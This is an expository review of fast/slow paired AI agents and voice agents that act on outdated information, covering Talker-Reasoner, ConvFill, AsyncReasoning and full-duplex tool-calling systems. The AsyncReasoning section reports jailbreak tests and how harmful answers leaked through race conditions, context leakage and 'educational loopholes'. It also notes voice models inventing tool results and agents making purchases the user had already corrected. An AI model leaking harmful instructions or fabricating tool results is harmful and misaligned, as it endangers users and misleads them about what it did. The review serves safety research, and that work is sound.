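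Experiments could measure how often a Talker can make up for an old belief. *CURATe* (2024), a test of whether assistants remember users' personal constraints, has a suitable format. In one conversation, the user mentions severe photosensitive epilepsy and three unrelated facts, asks three trivia questions, and then asks whether to go to an underground rave. A tester could run such conversations twice, once with an updated belief and once with the belief from before the user mentioned the constraint. The difference in unsafe recommendations would measure the harm from the delay.

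### The sleep coach in practice

Christakopoulou and colleagues built both parts of their sleep coach with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model. They evaluated the coach qualitatively by discussing example conversations, and didn't count how often the Talker answered too early.

In one conversation, the user asked for help planning a relaxing bedtime environment. The stored belief placed the conversation in the "understanding" phase, so the Talker asked what was disrupting the user's sleep. The user named noise and light and asked for a plan. The belief had not changed, and the Talker immediately wrote its own plan, with earplugs, a white-noise machine and blackout curtains.

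The user then asked for something more step-by-step, with resources. The belief changed to "planning" only at this point, and the Talker passed on the Reasoner's plan, which included links to videos. The plan's first step was to choose a calming wall color, which does nothing about noise, so the slower answer was more detailed but not obviously better.

The researchers call the early answers "snap judgements". These answers did no harm in this conversation. The researchers argue that the Talker does well when it is still getting to know the user, and badly when the user wants a multi-step plan or resources that require a tool.

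### Who decides to wait

To avoid answering from an old belief, the Talker waits for the Reasoner whenever the coaching phase is "planning". But the phase is a field in the stored belief, so the agent relies on the old belief to decide whether to wait for a new one.

In the example conversation, the belief still read "understanding" when the user first asked for a plan, so the rule let the Talker go ahead. When the user later wanted relaxing sounds added, the belief already read "planning", and the Reasoner produced the revision. The rule therefore works when the need for slow thinking lasts several messages, but fails when the latest message creates it. It would not have helped with the sedative, because that conversation was in the goal-setting phase.

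The printed conversation also doesn't show whether the plan came early because the Reasoner was too slow or because it had finished and chosen the wrong phase. Waiting for the Reasoner would help only in the first case.

Alternatively, the responder could decide from the message itself whether it needs deeper reasoning, which Christakopoulou and colleagues name as a goal for future work. *DUMA* (2023), an earlier two-part agent, already did this. Its fast part read the question and the dialogue so far, activated the slow part if the question seemed to need deeper analysis, and wrote its reply from the result. Such a responder could react to the word "sedative" but might not react to a user who has "started on my sister's little white pills", because recognizing that danger takes some of the reasoning that the design leaves to the slow part.

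A responder with an old belief can't always recognize that a message matters, but the surrounding software can detect that the belief is old. In the sedative example, it would compare the belief's version, 3, with the latest message, 5, which requires no judgment from a model. But the belief is behind on almost every turn, and waiting each time would bring back the delay that the design was meant to remove. As a compromise, the Talker could ask questions and acknowledge what it heard while the belief is behind, but not recommend a dose or confirm a plan. Someone would still have to define which replies count as recommendations.

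Designers can also limit how far the belief falls behind. Google's AMIE, a research system for medical conversations, also pairs a fast conversational agent with a slow planner. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep the planner's response time to one minute at most, to avoid "dissociation between the two agents". The fast agent replied in a few seconds, so a patient could still exchange several messages with it in that minute.

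*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version for video calls. This version updates the planner when the patient says something new, but starts deep reasoning at most once every 10 seconds. A warning that arrives just after one round starts may therefore wait almost 10 seconds for the next round to start, and then for that round to finish. To reduce mismatches, the planner focuses on high-level goals that seldom change, and the Talker's prompt prepares it for discrepancies.

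A planner can be useful even when it lags. In 20 simulated consultations, an automated grader gave the full video system 87 percent, against 71 percent for the Talker alone. The full system took an average of 2.6 seconds to reply, compared with 21.4 seconds for an earlier design that ran its parts in sequence. But a lagging planner's goals can include urgent advice, such as telling a patient to seek care if breathlessness worsens. In a separate study with patient actors, doctors reviewing the consultations noted that the system sometimes gave no advice about red flags, the signs of a possibly serious illness. Nagda and colleagues do not trace these omissions to the delay, and a Talker with a current plan could have made them too.

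### ConvFill: speaking until the answer arrives

*Don't Wait to Reply* puts the usual gap between two people's turns at about 200 milliseconds. A voice agent that waits for its Reasoner can take many times longer to reply.

*Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a small model keep talking until a larger one responds. The 
system, ConvFill, first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from a revised version with 2026 models. ConvFill transcribes the user's speech and sends the text to both models. The Reasoner, a frontier model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, queues short factual statements as it produces them. The Talker, which has between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, turns each statement into natural speech.

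If the queue is empty and the agent has nothing left to say, ConvFill's software inserts a silence marker. Its Talker responds with a filler phrase based only on the user's message, its own earlier phrases in that turn, and the recent history. Unlike DeepMind's Talker, it has no old belief to use while it waits.

In a study with 18 participants, the researchers measured the time from the transcribed message to the first complete sentence.

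| Task | Talker's first sentence | Reasoner's first sentence | Silence markers per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 0.54 s | 2.95 s | 1.16 |
| Questions about a set of documents | 0.98 s | 4.85 s | 1.34 |
| Questions about an email inbox | 0.48 s | 7.24 s | 2.35 |

In the email task, the Reasoner's first sentence came, on average, nearly seven seconds after the Talker's. Anything the user heard in that time came from the Talker, a small model that had not read the inbox.

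Participants rated ConvFill higher than a frontier model alone for responding promptly (4.24 against 3.46 out of 5), but lower for naturalness (3.83 against 4.41). On two sets of factual questions, its answers were at most 6.3 percentage points less accurate than the Reasoner's. Accuracy on such questions mainly reflects whether the user eventually gets the right answer, and a filler can do harm before then.

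### What the agent may assert before the facts arrive

ConvFill's fillers can be more substantive than "let me think". Srinivas and colleagues trained the Talkers on 290,571 examples, including about 112,000 fillers, which Claude Opus 4.6 generated. For most of the conversations, the prompt forbade generic phrases and required each filler to respond to what the user had just said, for instance by acknowledging it, restating the question or sharing "a brief relevant opinion". In the data adapted from existing dialogues, a filter also rejected fillers containing names that had not yet come up.

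An opinion can endorse a bad idea without adding any new names. If the user asks about taking the sedative at midnight, "midnight sounds like a sensible time" would satisfy these rules, and the user would hear it before the Reasoner looked up the medicine. ConvFill's Talker also receives only the current message and the exchange before it, while the Reasoner receives the whole conversation. The Talker's input would include the sedative from message 4 but not the early drive, which the user mentioned earlier.

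The researchers checked the fillers with a language model that classifies whether one sentence contradicts another. On MultiWOZ, a collection of long conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants, between 81.0 and 85.9 percent of fillers contradicted nothing in the Reasoner's statements for that turn, depending on the Talker. By this measure, roughly one filler in six contradicted what the Reasoner then said, though the classifier makes mistakes and many of the contradictions may have been trivial. On simpler everyday conversations, at least 95.6 percent of fillers contradicted nothing. Larger Talkers did slightly worse on MultiWOZ, so using a larger one isn't an obvious fix.

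Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the Talker "may not immediately comply with safety constraints", because it produces fillers before the Reasoner responds. A safeguard inside the Reasoner therefore can't keep the user from hearing an unsafe filler. The Reasoner can correct the filler afterward, but Srinivas and colleagues cite evidence that repeated revisions reduce users' trust.

The safest fillers make no claim about the answer. An agent can acknowledge the question, repeat it, or say that it is checking, if it is. It should not reassure, recommend or agree until it has the facts. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a simple way to enforce this for tool calls. A developer writes a fixed message for each tool, long enough to cover the expected wait, and the agent speaks it as soon as the model generates the call. The developer can review every message in advance, but the agent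 will sometimes repeat itself.

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) keeps the opening filler, then has the agent speak short statements drawn from its unfinished reasoning. A control strategy determines when to generate more of this speech and when to cancel it. These statements are better informed than filler, but later reasoning may overturn a conclusion the agent has already spoken.

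## AsyncReasoning: one model that writes its answer while it is still thinking

Talker-Reasoner and ConvFill pass information between two components, and that information can arrive late. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) describes AsyncReasoning, a method that avoids this handover by having one model think and write its answer at the same time, using one memory. It works on existing models without further training.

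A reasoning model normally writes out private thoughts before it answers, which makes it more accurate but slower. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the open model Qwen3-32B got 94 percent right with thinking and 84 percent without. A user listening through speech software would have waited through an average of 650 seconds of silence per problem with thinking, compared with 1.6 seconds without. AsyncReasoning also scored 94 percent, but it cut the silence to 102 seconds and produced the first token of its answer after 4.3 seconds.

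### Two views of one memory

For each token it processes, a language model stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, in a *cache*. To choose the next token, it computes a *query* and compares it with all the stored keys. The better a key matches, the more its value influences the result. On its own, this comparison ignores word order, so most models encode it by rotating each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text.

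AsyncReasoning divides the cache into three blocks: the user's input, the private thoughts and the public response. The same model acts as both the *thinker* and the *writer*, and each role has a view with the blocks in a different order. In the writer's view, the input is followed by the thoughts and then the response, as if the model had finished thinking and was partway through its answer. In the thinker's view, the response comes before the thoughts, as if it belonged to an earlier turn of the conversation. Both views therefore look like the ordinary sequences the model was trained on.

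The rotations make this cheap. Let ρ(*q*, *i*) be the query *q* rotated for position *i*, and let *k* be a key at position *j*. Rotating both by the same angle doesn't change how well they match, so only the distance between them counts:

ρ(*q*, *i*) · ρ(*k*, *j*) = ρ(*q*, *i* − *j*) · *k*

The software can therefore store each key once, with its position counted from the start of its own block, and move a whole block by changing the rotation of the query. Suppose there are 100 tokens of thoughts and 30 of response. In the writer's view, the newest response token is 129 places after the first thought token and 29 places after the first response token. The software therefore rotates the writer's query by 129 positions when comparing it with the thoughts and by 29 when comparing it with the response. It rotates the thinker's query by 99 positions for the thoughts and 129 for the response. The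 model can then produce the next thought token and the next response token in the same step.

The writer can use each thought almost as soon as it is generated, whereas DeepMind's Talker could be several messages behind. When AsyncReasoning's writer misses a warning, it is usually because the thinker hasn't generated it yet.

Sharing a cache has a theoretical drawback. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), which presents a programming framework based on similar views, notes that when several streams write while reading each other, the result is "not equivalent to any sequential inference". A stored key reflects the text that was visible when the model computed it. An early thought may have been computed beside a ten-word response, and its keys stay in the cache after the response has grown to 200 words. No one-at-a-time order would produce the same cache, so the process is not serializable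 in the sense used for databases. The math scores suggest that the model can still use the cache well.

The thinker may also not have access to what the user has been told. The paper's main description says the thinker reads the response, but its implementation notes list only the input and the thinker's own thoughts in the thinker's view. The notes place the response in the writer's view and in a third view that the software uses to decide when to pause. Yakushev and colleagues tried showing the thinker the response and encouraging it to think about working in parallel. This made the system somewhat faster but less accurate, and erratic on some tests. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* instead adds everything the agent has said aloud to the reasoning before the final answer, to keep the two consistent. A thinker has to see a mistaken statement to retract it, but a model trained for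 consistency might defend the mistake instead.

### When the writer pauses

The model's own predictions determine when the writer waits. After each paragraph of thoughts, or after 20 thinking tokens if that comes sooner, the software inserts a question about whether the thoughts are far enough ahead for the writer to continue. It then compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If the result is "yes", the thinker and writer both continue; otherwise the writer pauses until a later check gives "yes". The software then hides the question so that it doesn't disturb the reasoning. The writer also pauses after each paragraph it writes until new thoughts arrive.

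In AsyncReasoning, the staleness window lasts from one "yes" to the next question. In those 20 steps, the writer can produce about 15 English words, or roughly six seconds of speech. If the thinker discovers a danger during that time, the writer's next word can already reflect it, but AsyncReasoning cannot take back the words it has sent. If the thinker wrongly answers "yes" to the next question, the writer can continue for another 20 steps.

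Speech leaves a little more time to catch errors, because the software usually generates words before the loudspeaker plays them. One variant of AsyncReasoning paused the writer whenever more than 10 seconds of unplayed speech had built up, but it used this buffer only to set the pace. A voice product could also delete unplayed words when the thinker finds a problem, so that words would be committed when they are played rather than when they are written. Text on a screen has no such buffer unless a developer adds one.

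Asking more often shortens the window but takes extra computation. With a question every 10 tokens instead of every 100, the first token of the answer came after 3.3 seconds instead of 10.9, but total silence rose from 88 to 118 seconds. Accuracy stayed between 92 and 94 percent.

Asking the model more often helps only if it answers correctly, and it seems biased toward "yes". When Yakushev and colleagues reversed the question so that "yes" meant "pause", the writer paused more often. With the normal wording, the same bias makes the writer continue when it should pause, which is the more dangerous mistake.

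Small models did worst. On the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved 81 percent when it thought first, 36 percent with AsyncReasoning and 32 percent with no thinking. Its writer started immediately and almost never paused, so the thinking hardly helped. The researchers traced many of the small models' errors to premature answers.

Adding a fixed bonus to the score for "yes" reduced both silence and accuracy. Developers could instead add a bonus for "no", which should make the writer more cautious. They could also have a program hold the writer until the thinker reports that a safety check is complete, rather than rely on the model's judgment for safety. The framework in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* supports locks and event signals that could do this.

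### The safety test

Yakushev and colleagues tested whether background thinking could stop harmful answers in time. They gave Qwen3-32B 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained harmful instructions someone could act on.

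An earlier version of the paper compares five setups. One uses separate safety prompts that tell the thinker to check the request first and the writer to wait for the result. Another gives the thinker and the writer the same safety prompt and blocks the writer until the thinker has produced 1,024 tokens.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 6.5% | 84% |
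| Thinking first | 12.5% | 94% |
| AsyncReasoning | 10.0% | 94% |
| AsyncReasoning, separate safety prompts | 2.0% | 89% |
| AsyncReasoning, shared safety prompt and head start | 0.5% | 77% |

Thinking alone made the model less safe. It sometimes reasoned its way into answering, for instance by adopting a helpful persona or focusing too much on the technical side of the request. Instructing the model to check for safety as it thought made it safer.

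The latest revision adds a comparison with a model that receives a safety prompt and finishes thinking before it answers. No attacks on this model succeeded, compared with 0.5 percent of attacks on AsyncReasoning with a safety prompt. The model that thought first took 32.3 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, while AsyncReasoning took 22.2 seconds. AsyncReasoning was therefore nearly as safe and cut the wait by about a third. But 22 seconds is a long pause in a conversation, and much longer than the 4.3 seconds that default AsyncReasoning needed on math problems.

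The results of 0 and 0.5 percent differ by a single answer out of 200. At the usual 95 percent level, zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, and one with a rate of up to about 2.4 percent. The gap between default AsyncReasoning and thinking first, 20 successful attacks against 25, is also small enough to be chance, but the drop from 20 to one is too large for that.

In the five-way comparison, the setup with the lowest rate was also the least asynchronous, because its writer could not output anything for the first 1,024 tokens. This result is as much evidence for waiting as for thinking in the background. That setup lost 17 percentage points on MATH-500 and scored below the model that didn't think at all. The setup with separate prompts lost only five points, but four attacks succeeded against it.

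A second test used all 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench collection. Attacks succeeded in 3.27 percent of cases when the model thought before answering, 1.15 percent with default AsyncReasoning, and never with AsyncReasoning plus a safety prompt. Yakushev and colleagues suggest that the asynchronous design may itself be somewhat safer, because the thinker can flag a danger before the writer commits to a harmful answer. However, no attacks succeeded against the model without thinking either. An asynchronous writer that starts early may just behave more like a model that doesn't think, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

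These results all come from one model with 32 billion parameters, and no independent group appears to have repeated them. The scoring may also miss cases where the model writes a few harmful words and then refuses, since those words might not amount to usable instructions.

### How the failures happened

The researchers sorted the successful attacks on AsyncReasoning into three kinds:

- In a *race condition*, the writer starts helping at once. The thinker later concludes that the request is unsafe, but the user already has part of the harmful answer.
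- In *context leakage*, the thinker recalls technical details in order to judge the request, and the writer passes them on as the answer.
- In an *educational loophole*, the thinker explains why something is dangerous, and the writer turns the explanation into instructions without the warnings.

| Setup | Race condition | Context leakage | Educational loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncReasoning | 1 | 13 | 5 |
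| Separate safety prompts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared safety prompt and head start | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the race condition is a missed update in the sense of the earlier sections, and it accounts for one of the 19 classified failures in the default setup. Context leakage is nearly the reverse, because the writer had the latest thoughts but used them before the thinker had finished judging them. Database engineers call a similar fault a *dirty read*, in which one transaction reads changes that another has not yet committed and may still cancel. The corresponding remedy would be to show the writer only the thoughts that the thinker has released, which would bring back some of the delay.

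With the separate safety prompts, the leakage disappeared and three of the four remaining failures were race conditions. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the mechanism, since a prompt can tell the writer to wait for the safety check but can't force it to. The head start did force it to wait, and no race conditions remained. Yakushev and colleagues therefore recommend strict gating for highly sensitive uses. A head start of fixed length is a crude gate, though, because it delays the answer to a harmless question by the full amount, and a difficult safety check may outlast it. Holding the writer until the check has finished would avoid both problems.

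Another approach is to separate checking from problem-solving. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) proposes separate, parallel token streams for reading, solving and auditing. An auditor could then examine dangerous details without adding them to the text that the writer uses for the answer, provided the writer can't read the auditing stream.

The researchers also say that developers should keep their usual safeguards, such as output filters, because faster streaming may release unsafe text before the model detects a need to pause. A filter can also act too late. *FreoStream* (2026) describes one that judges each token as the model produces it. When it flags a token as unsafe, a slower verifier reasons about where the text is heading, and the filter blocks the answer only if the verifier agrees. This prevents many needless refusals, but the answer continues while the verifier works. Holding back the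 flagged text until the verifier decides would prevent its early release and delay only the suspicious passages.

### Information that arrives during the answer

In the safety test, the model had the whole request from the start, and the only new information was its own conclusion. Yakushev and colleagues also tested what happens when the user sends more information partway through. A model that thinks before it answers must either discard its unfinished thoughts or ignore the new information until it is done. AsyncReasoning can add the information to the cache and continue.

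For this test, the researchers had GPT-5 split each MATH-500 problem in two. The first part left something out or contained an error, and the second part supplied or corrected it, like a user who adds a message 10 to 30 seconds after asking. They kept a split problem only if Qwen3-32B failed with the first part alone and succeeded with both. Of the 500 problems, 473 passed this automatic check, and the researchers revised the rest partly by hand. They also used 103 math problems from *Lost in Conversation*, which are split into about 5.5 parts on average.

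The software inserted each later part after a set number of steps, at the next paragraph boundary. When the parts came early, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B did almost as well as when they had the full problem from the start. Accuracy fell as the parts came later, and fell more on problems with more parts. The researchers did not handle parts that arrived after the answer was complete, and they note that such cases could lower accuracy further.

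Results also depended on where the software put the new information. Adding it to the input block worked well, and adding it to all three blocks worked best when the information came late. If the software left it out of the input block, accuracy dropped sharply even when the thinker's or writer's block contained it, so a message can be in the model's memory and still have little influence. Putting the information in the input block and only a short notice that new input had arrived in the others generally worked less well than repeating the information itself.

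Nobody tested warnings in this way, and the math problems are an imperfect guide to them. Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a toilet and, while the writer is partway through a paragraph recommending vinegar, adds that there is already bleach in the bowl. Mixing the two releases toxic chlorine gas. The software holds the message until the paragraph ends, so the writer finishes recommending vinegar. With the message in all three blocks, the next paragraph will probably contain a correction, but the user may already have poured the vinegar.

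This would count as a success on a math test, where only the final answer is scored and a wrong statement carries no penalty if the model corrects it later. When the model is sent a warning, the early statement may itself do harm, even if the model later corrects it. A suitable test would count the unsafe sentences that reach the user after the warning arrives, including those written while the warning waits for a paragraph boundary. It would also include warnings that arrive just after the answer ends, when AsyncReasoning has no running process left to receive them.

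For warnings, the software could stop the writer as soon as any message arrives, insert the message, and let the writer resume only after the thinker has reasoned about it. The drawback would be a short pause whenever the user adds something harmless. Yakushev and colleagues suggest further protections in the product, such as marking unfinished answers as provisional, giving users a way to interrupt or roll back, and recording when a late message changes the plan. They also point out that an attacker could do harm by using a late message to steer an answer that began safely. A new message therefore needs the same safety check as the original request.

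## Voice agents that call tools before the user has finished speaking

People often correct a spoken request before they finish the sentence. For example, someone might ask for a flight to Rome and a second later say "sorry, Milan". A voice agent that acts on the first half of the sentence can carry out the request before the user corrects it.

### Listening and talking at once

Older voice assistants take turns with the user. The main model starts work only after a small program called a turn detector decides that the user has finished speaking. If the detector decides too soon, the assistant cuts the user off. *Full-duplex* speech models listen and talk at the same time, so they can stay quiet through a pause, say "mm-hmm", or stop when the user interrupts. GPT-Live works this way, with no turn detector between the user and the speech model.

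A full-duplex model has to process sound continuously, which is easier for a small model, but large models are better at using tools and answering hard questions. Some speech models, including GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live, call tools themselves. A newer arrangement pairs a live speech model (the responder) with a background agent (the deliberator). OpenAI, for example, lets developers connect GPT-Live-1 to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. ConvFill divided the work similarly, but the newer background agents also book, buy and cancel things.

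Other software needs the conversation in separate messages, and it is hard to tell where one ends. Uberti and Malkani write that every method of dividing the conversation gives up freshness to gain certainty. They explain that GPT-Live's server keeps the newest message provisional, because its words, timing and even its speaker may change as more speech arrives. The server keeps a speculative record for the screen and a final one for logs.

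An agent about to call a tool faces the same trade-off. Xu and colleagues separate the question of whether the user has stopped speaking from the question of whether there is enough evidence to act on the current interpretation. They point out that some early dialogue systems stored partial interpretations as linked units, so that a correction to one could spread to everything built on it.

### What commercial services leave to the developer

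A model uses a tool by issuing a *function call*, which asks the application to run a function such as `book_ticket`. The call is *non-blocking* if the conversation can continue while it runs. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes all calls as non-blocking by default, while Google's *Tool use with Live API* tells developers to declare which functions are non-blocking. In Google Cloud's example, a user asks for the 2 p.m. flight to New York. The model issues the booking call at once, then tells the user the time in New York while the booking runs.

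The developer can choose what happens when the result comes back. `SILENT` adds it to the model's context without an announcement, `WHEN_IDLE` waits for the current exchange to end, and `INTERRUPT` announces it immediately, even if the model then skips a question the user has just asked. None of these settings checks whether the user still wants the booking.

Google Cloud also warns that the model occasionally repeats a call while the first is still pending, and suggests that the application ignore the repeat. But if the application identifies repeats by function name alone, it will also discard a second booking call that changes New York to Boston. It needs to compare the arguments too, and treat a change in them as a possible correction.

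According to Bakkum (2025), in *Developer notes on the Realtime API*, OpenAI's earlier voice models sometimes invented the result of a tool call that had not yet returned. OpenAI now inserts a placeholder result so that the model says it is still waiting.

OpenAI makes the application responsible for permissions, confirmations and the state of each task in GPT-Live. Background work can continue when the user interrupts, and the application is left to finish or cancel it. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, keeps a GPT-Live delegation running when the user talks over the assistant, and the model can cancel a tool on request only if the developer has marked it as cancellable. A user who says "no, wait" may therefore stop the assistant's speech while the task continues.

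OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both sides of a live conversation. When they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, or end the call in higher-risk cases. Because these checks look for unsafe content, they would not flag a booking merely for being outdated.

### One hundred hesitant requests

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how voice agents handle requests from real people who hesitate and change their minds. It used 100 recordings from 12 speakers, some of them non-native English speakers, made mostly with built-in microphones in ordinary rooms. The recordings include fillers such as "um", pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections. Each request needed one or more tool calls for travel, finance, housing or online shopping. The tools were mock programs that returned fixed results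 instantly, so any delay came from the voice system.

Five of the six systems were speech models. The sixth was a *cascade*, in which Whisper transcribed the speech, GPT-4o reasoned and called the tools, and another program spoke the reply. An agent passed if it called exactly the expected tools with every argument right, as judged by GPT-4o.

The paper describes 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but every score it gives for them is a multiple of 1/17. The best score, 0.588, is 10 out of 17, and the cascade's 0.176 is 3 out of 17. The table below converts the scores to counts and subtracts them from each system's overall passes to show how the system did on the other 83 recordings.

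| System | Tool calls made before the user finished | Passed, with self-correction (of 17) | Passed, all others (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 10 (59%) | 50 (60%) |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 8 (47%) | 41 (49%) |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 6 (35%) | 48 (58%) |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 6 (35%) | 35 (42%) |
| Grok | 41.6% | 5 (29%) | 38 (46%) |
| Cascade | not reported | 3 (18%) | 42 (51%) |

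With so few recordings, GPT-Realtime's result is compatible with a true rate from 33 to 82 percent, and the cascade's with one from 4 to 43 percent. The difference between the first- and last-ranked systems is probably real, but the top two are only two recordings apart. A study would need about 280 recordings per system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small.

Lin and colleagues stress that even GPT-Realtime failed on over 40 percent of cases with self-corrections. It also failed on 40 percent of cases without them, so the corrections may have caused few of the failures in the first group. The same is true of Gemini Live 2.5. Corrections seem to have raised the failure rates of Gemini Live 3.1, Grok and the cascade much more.

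The pass rule may also exaggerate the harm. An agent that searched for flights to Rome, heard the correction and then searched for flights to Milan would fail for making an extra call, even though the first search did no damage.

### Does early processing explain the failures?

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that models commit to details before the correction arrives, so early processing "locks in" the outdated request. Their main example is a recording in which the user changes the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June.

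| System | First tool call, relative to the end of the user's speech | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 2.47 s before | Wrong |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 2.27 s before | Wrong (Rome) |
| Ultravox | 0.18 s before | Right |
| Cascade | 1.79 s after | Wrong (Rome) |
| GPT-Realtime | 2.55 s after | Right |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 4.23 s after | Right |

Gemini Live 3.1 fits the explanation well. But Ultravox also called the tool before the user had finished, and it got the details right, presumably because it had already heard both corrections. The cascade waited until the user had finished but still used Rome.

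The cascade was the slowest system overall, taking an average of 10.1 seconds to deliver its answer, compared with 4.3 for Gemini Live 3.1. Yet it did worst on corrections, so speed alone can't be the cause. Lin and colleagues suggest that Whisper may finalize its transcript before the correction arrives, in which case GPT-4o never receives it. Other results in the paper make this plausible, because they show that the cascade often treated the user's turn as finished too early. It started talking before the user had finished in 33 percent of its turns, and on one recording with no hesitation it started 2.4 seconds too early.

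When the system calls the tool therefore matters less than when it last takes in the user's words. Here, *t*(read) is the moment the transcript closes. If the cascade closes the transcript at "Rome" and then reasons for several seconds, its staleness window is longer than that of a fast model that keeps listening until it calls the tool.

Comparing the systems gives the explanation only weak support. GPT-Realtime made the fewest early calls and handled corrections best, while Grok made the most early calls and was the worst of the speech models at handling corrections. But the two Gemini models made early calls at nearly the same rate, and corrections appear to have lowered one model's pass rate by 2 percentage points and the other's by 23.

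Gemini Live 3.1 also sometimes called tools without speaking, which makes outdated actions harder to catch because the user hears nothing to object to. It gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 recordings, and it called tools in 86 percent of those cases.

### Telling staleness from misunderstanding

An agent may call a tool with the wrong city because it made the call before the user said "Milan", or because the user had said "Milan" but the word hadn't reached the model that made the call. Both are missed updates. The model may also have had the whole sentence and misread it, in which case fresher input wouldn't help.

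To distinguish these cases, a log would need three timestamps for every recording: when the user finished the correction, when the correction entered the acting model's input, and when the model issued the call. In their example, Lin and colleagues report only the time of the call, measured from the end of the speech.

Some experiments on the same recordings would help too:

- Give the model the complete sentence at once. If it still chooses Rome, it misunderstood.
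- Play the sentence live, but have software hold every call until the user has finished. Failures that disappear were due to early calls.
- Replace the cascade's live transcript with a correct one. Failures that disappear were due to the transcript, either because it closed too early or because Whisper misheard.
- Have the same speakers make the same requests without changing their minds. This measures how often the agent fails anyway.

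### New York, then Boston

In another example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks for a flight to New York and then says "actually, wait... make that Boston". The table below shows how two hypothetical agents handle that request, with invented timings. Both can search for flights and buy tickets, but the second waits for the user to confirm before making any purchase.

| Time | User | Agent without a hold | Agent with a hold |
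|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Finishes saying "New York" | Listens | Listens |
| 1.8 s | Pauses | Searches for New York flights | Searches for New York flights |
| 2.4 s | Starts to say "actually" | Buys a New York ticket | Drafts a New York purchase, labeled version 1 |
| 3.6 s | Finishes saying "Boston" | Hears the correction too late | Moves the request to version 2 and drops the draft |
| 4.0 s | Waits | Searches for Boston flights | Searches for Boston flights |
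| 4.8 s | Waits | Buys a Boston ticket | Reads out the Boston flight and asks whether to book it |
| 8.0 s | Says "yes" to the second agent | Has bought two tickets | Buys the Boston ticket |

Both agents searched for New York flights during the pause. Although the purchase needed to wait, searching early was a reasonable gamble because a search changes nothing and would have saved time if the user had stuck with New York.

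Instead of asking, the agent could buy the ticket after one second of silence. The user would wait less, and the agent would still catch the correction here, which came 0.9 seconds after "New York". But it would miss the correction if the user thought for three seconds before changing the city. The timer also depends on detecting the end of speech correctly, which the cascade often failed to do. Reading the flight out takes longer, but the user hears what the agent is about to do and can object.

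The user might say "yes... no, the later one", so the application still needs a commit-time check that refuses the purchase if the request has changed to version 3.

### Who keeps track of the task

Three research systems from autumn 2026 pair a full-duplex speech model with a background agent, and they handle changes to tasks already in progress differently.

*SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple handover. When the live model starts to speak, it decides whether to answer by itself or delegate. If it delegates, the background agent receives a snapshot of the conversation, infers the user's request and carries it out. In the paper's tests, each call to the background model took a simulated 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, so a task with four calls ran for 6 to 10 seconds on the same snapshot. When the result arrives, the software adds it to the live model's context, and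 that model has to determine whether and how to use it.

*Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a separate decision model, instead of the speech model, to decide which task a user's words should change. The software records every request with a version number in a *Task Ledger*. Suppose an agent is writing a browser game and planning snacks when the user says "make it sixty dollars". The software lists the permitted changes to each live task, and the decision model picks one. Ordinary code then checks that the chosen version is still current. If the decision model is less than 80 percent confident, no task changes, and the agent answers or asks what the user meant.

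Before a background worker in Jarvis carries out a plan, the software also compares the current conversation with the one the plan was based on. If the user has since corrected an order number, the worker plans again. If the only change is speech that the system hasn't yet confirmed, a further check lets the plan go ahead only if the speech is clearly unrelated to the task. In the flight example, the word "actually" should be enough to delay the purchase. However, the comparison happens inside Jarvis, so a correction that arrives after the request has gone to the airline is still too late.

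*DuplexAgent-RSI* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a versioned ledger. In one example, a user asks for last night's match result and then says "actually, the women's match" while the search is running. The system should revise the existing task rather than start a second one, and should not read out the men's score when it arrives.

| | SALMONN-duo | Jarvis | DuplexAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
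| Where the state of a task is kept | In the live model's conversation context | In a versioned ledger | In a versioned ledger |
| How a new remark reaches running work | The live model can delegate again, with a new snapshot | A decision model picks a change, and code checks the version | One module matches the remark to a task and updates the ledger |
| What happens to an outdated result | The live model receives it and decides what to say | Code discards it | The ledger records it but blocks its delivery |

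### Task success and response safety

*τ-Voice* is a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A simulated caller phones the agent, and the test checks the final state of the company's database. Yu and colleagues used a version without interruptions, background noise or varied speakers, and gave SALMONN-duo's background agent a perfect transcript. They used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the replies invented facts or broke company policy.

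| System | Tasks completed | Hallucination score (lower is better) | Policy score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| SALMONN-duo, first training stage | 57% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| The same, but always delegating | 65% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| With rewards for success and safe replies | 63% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| With a further penalty for needless delegation | 64% | 0.72 | 0.67 |

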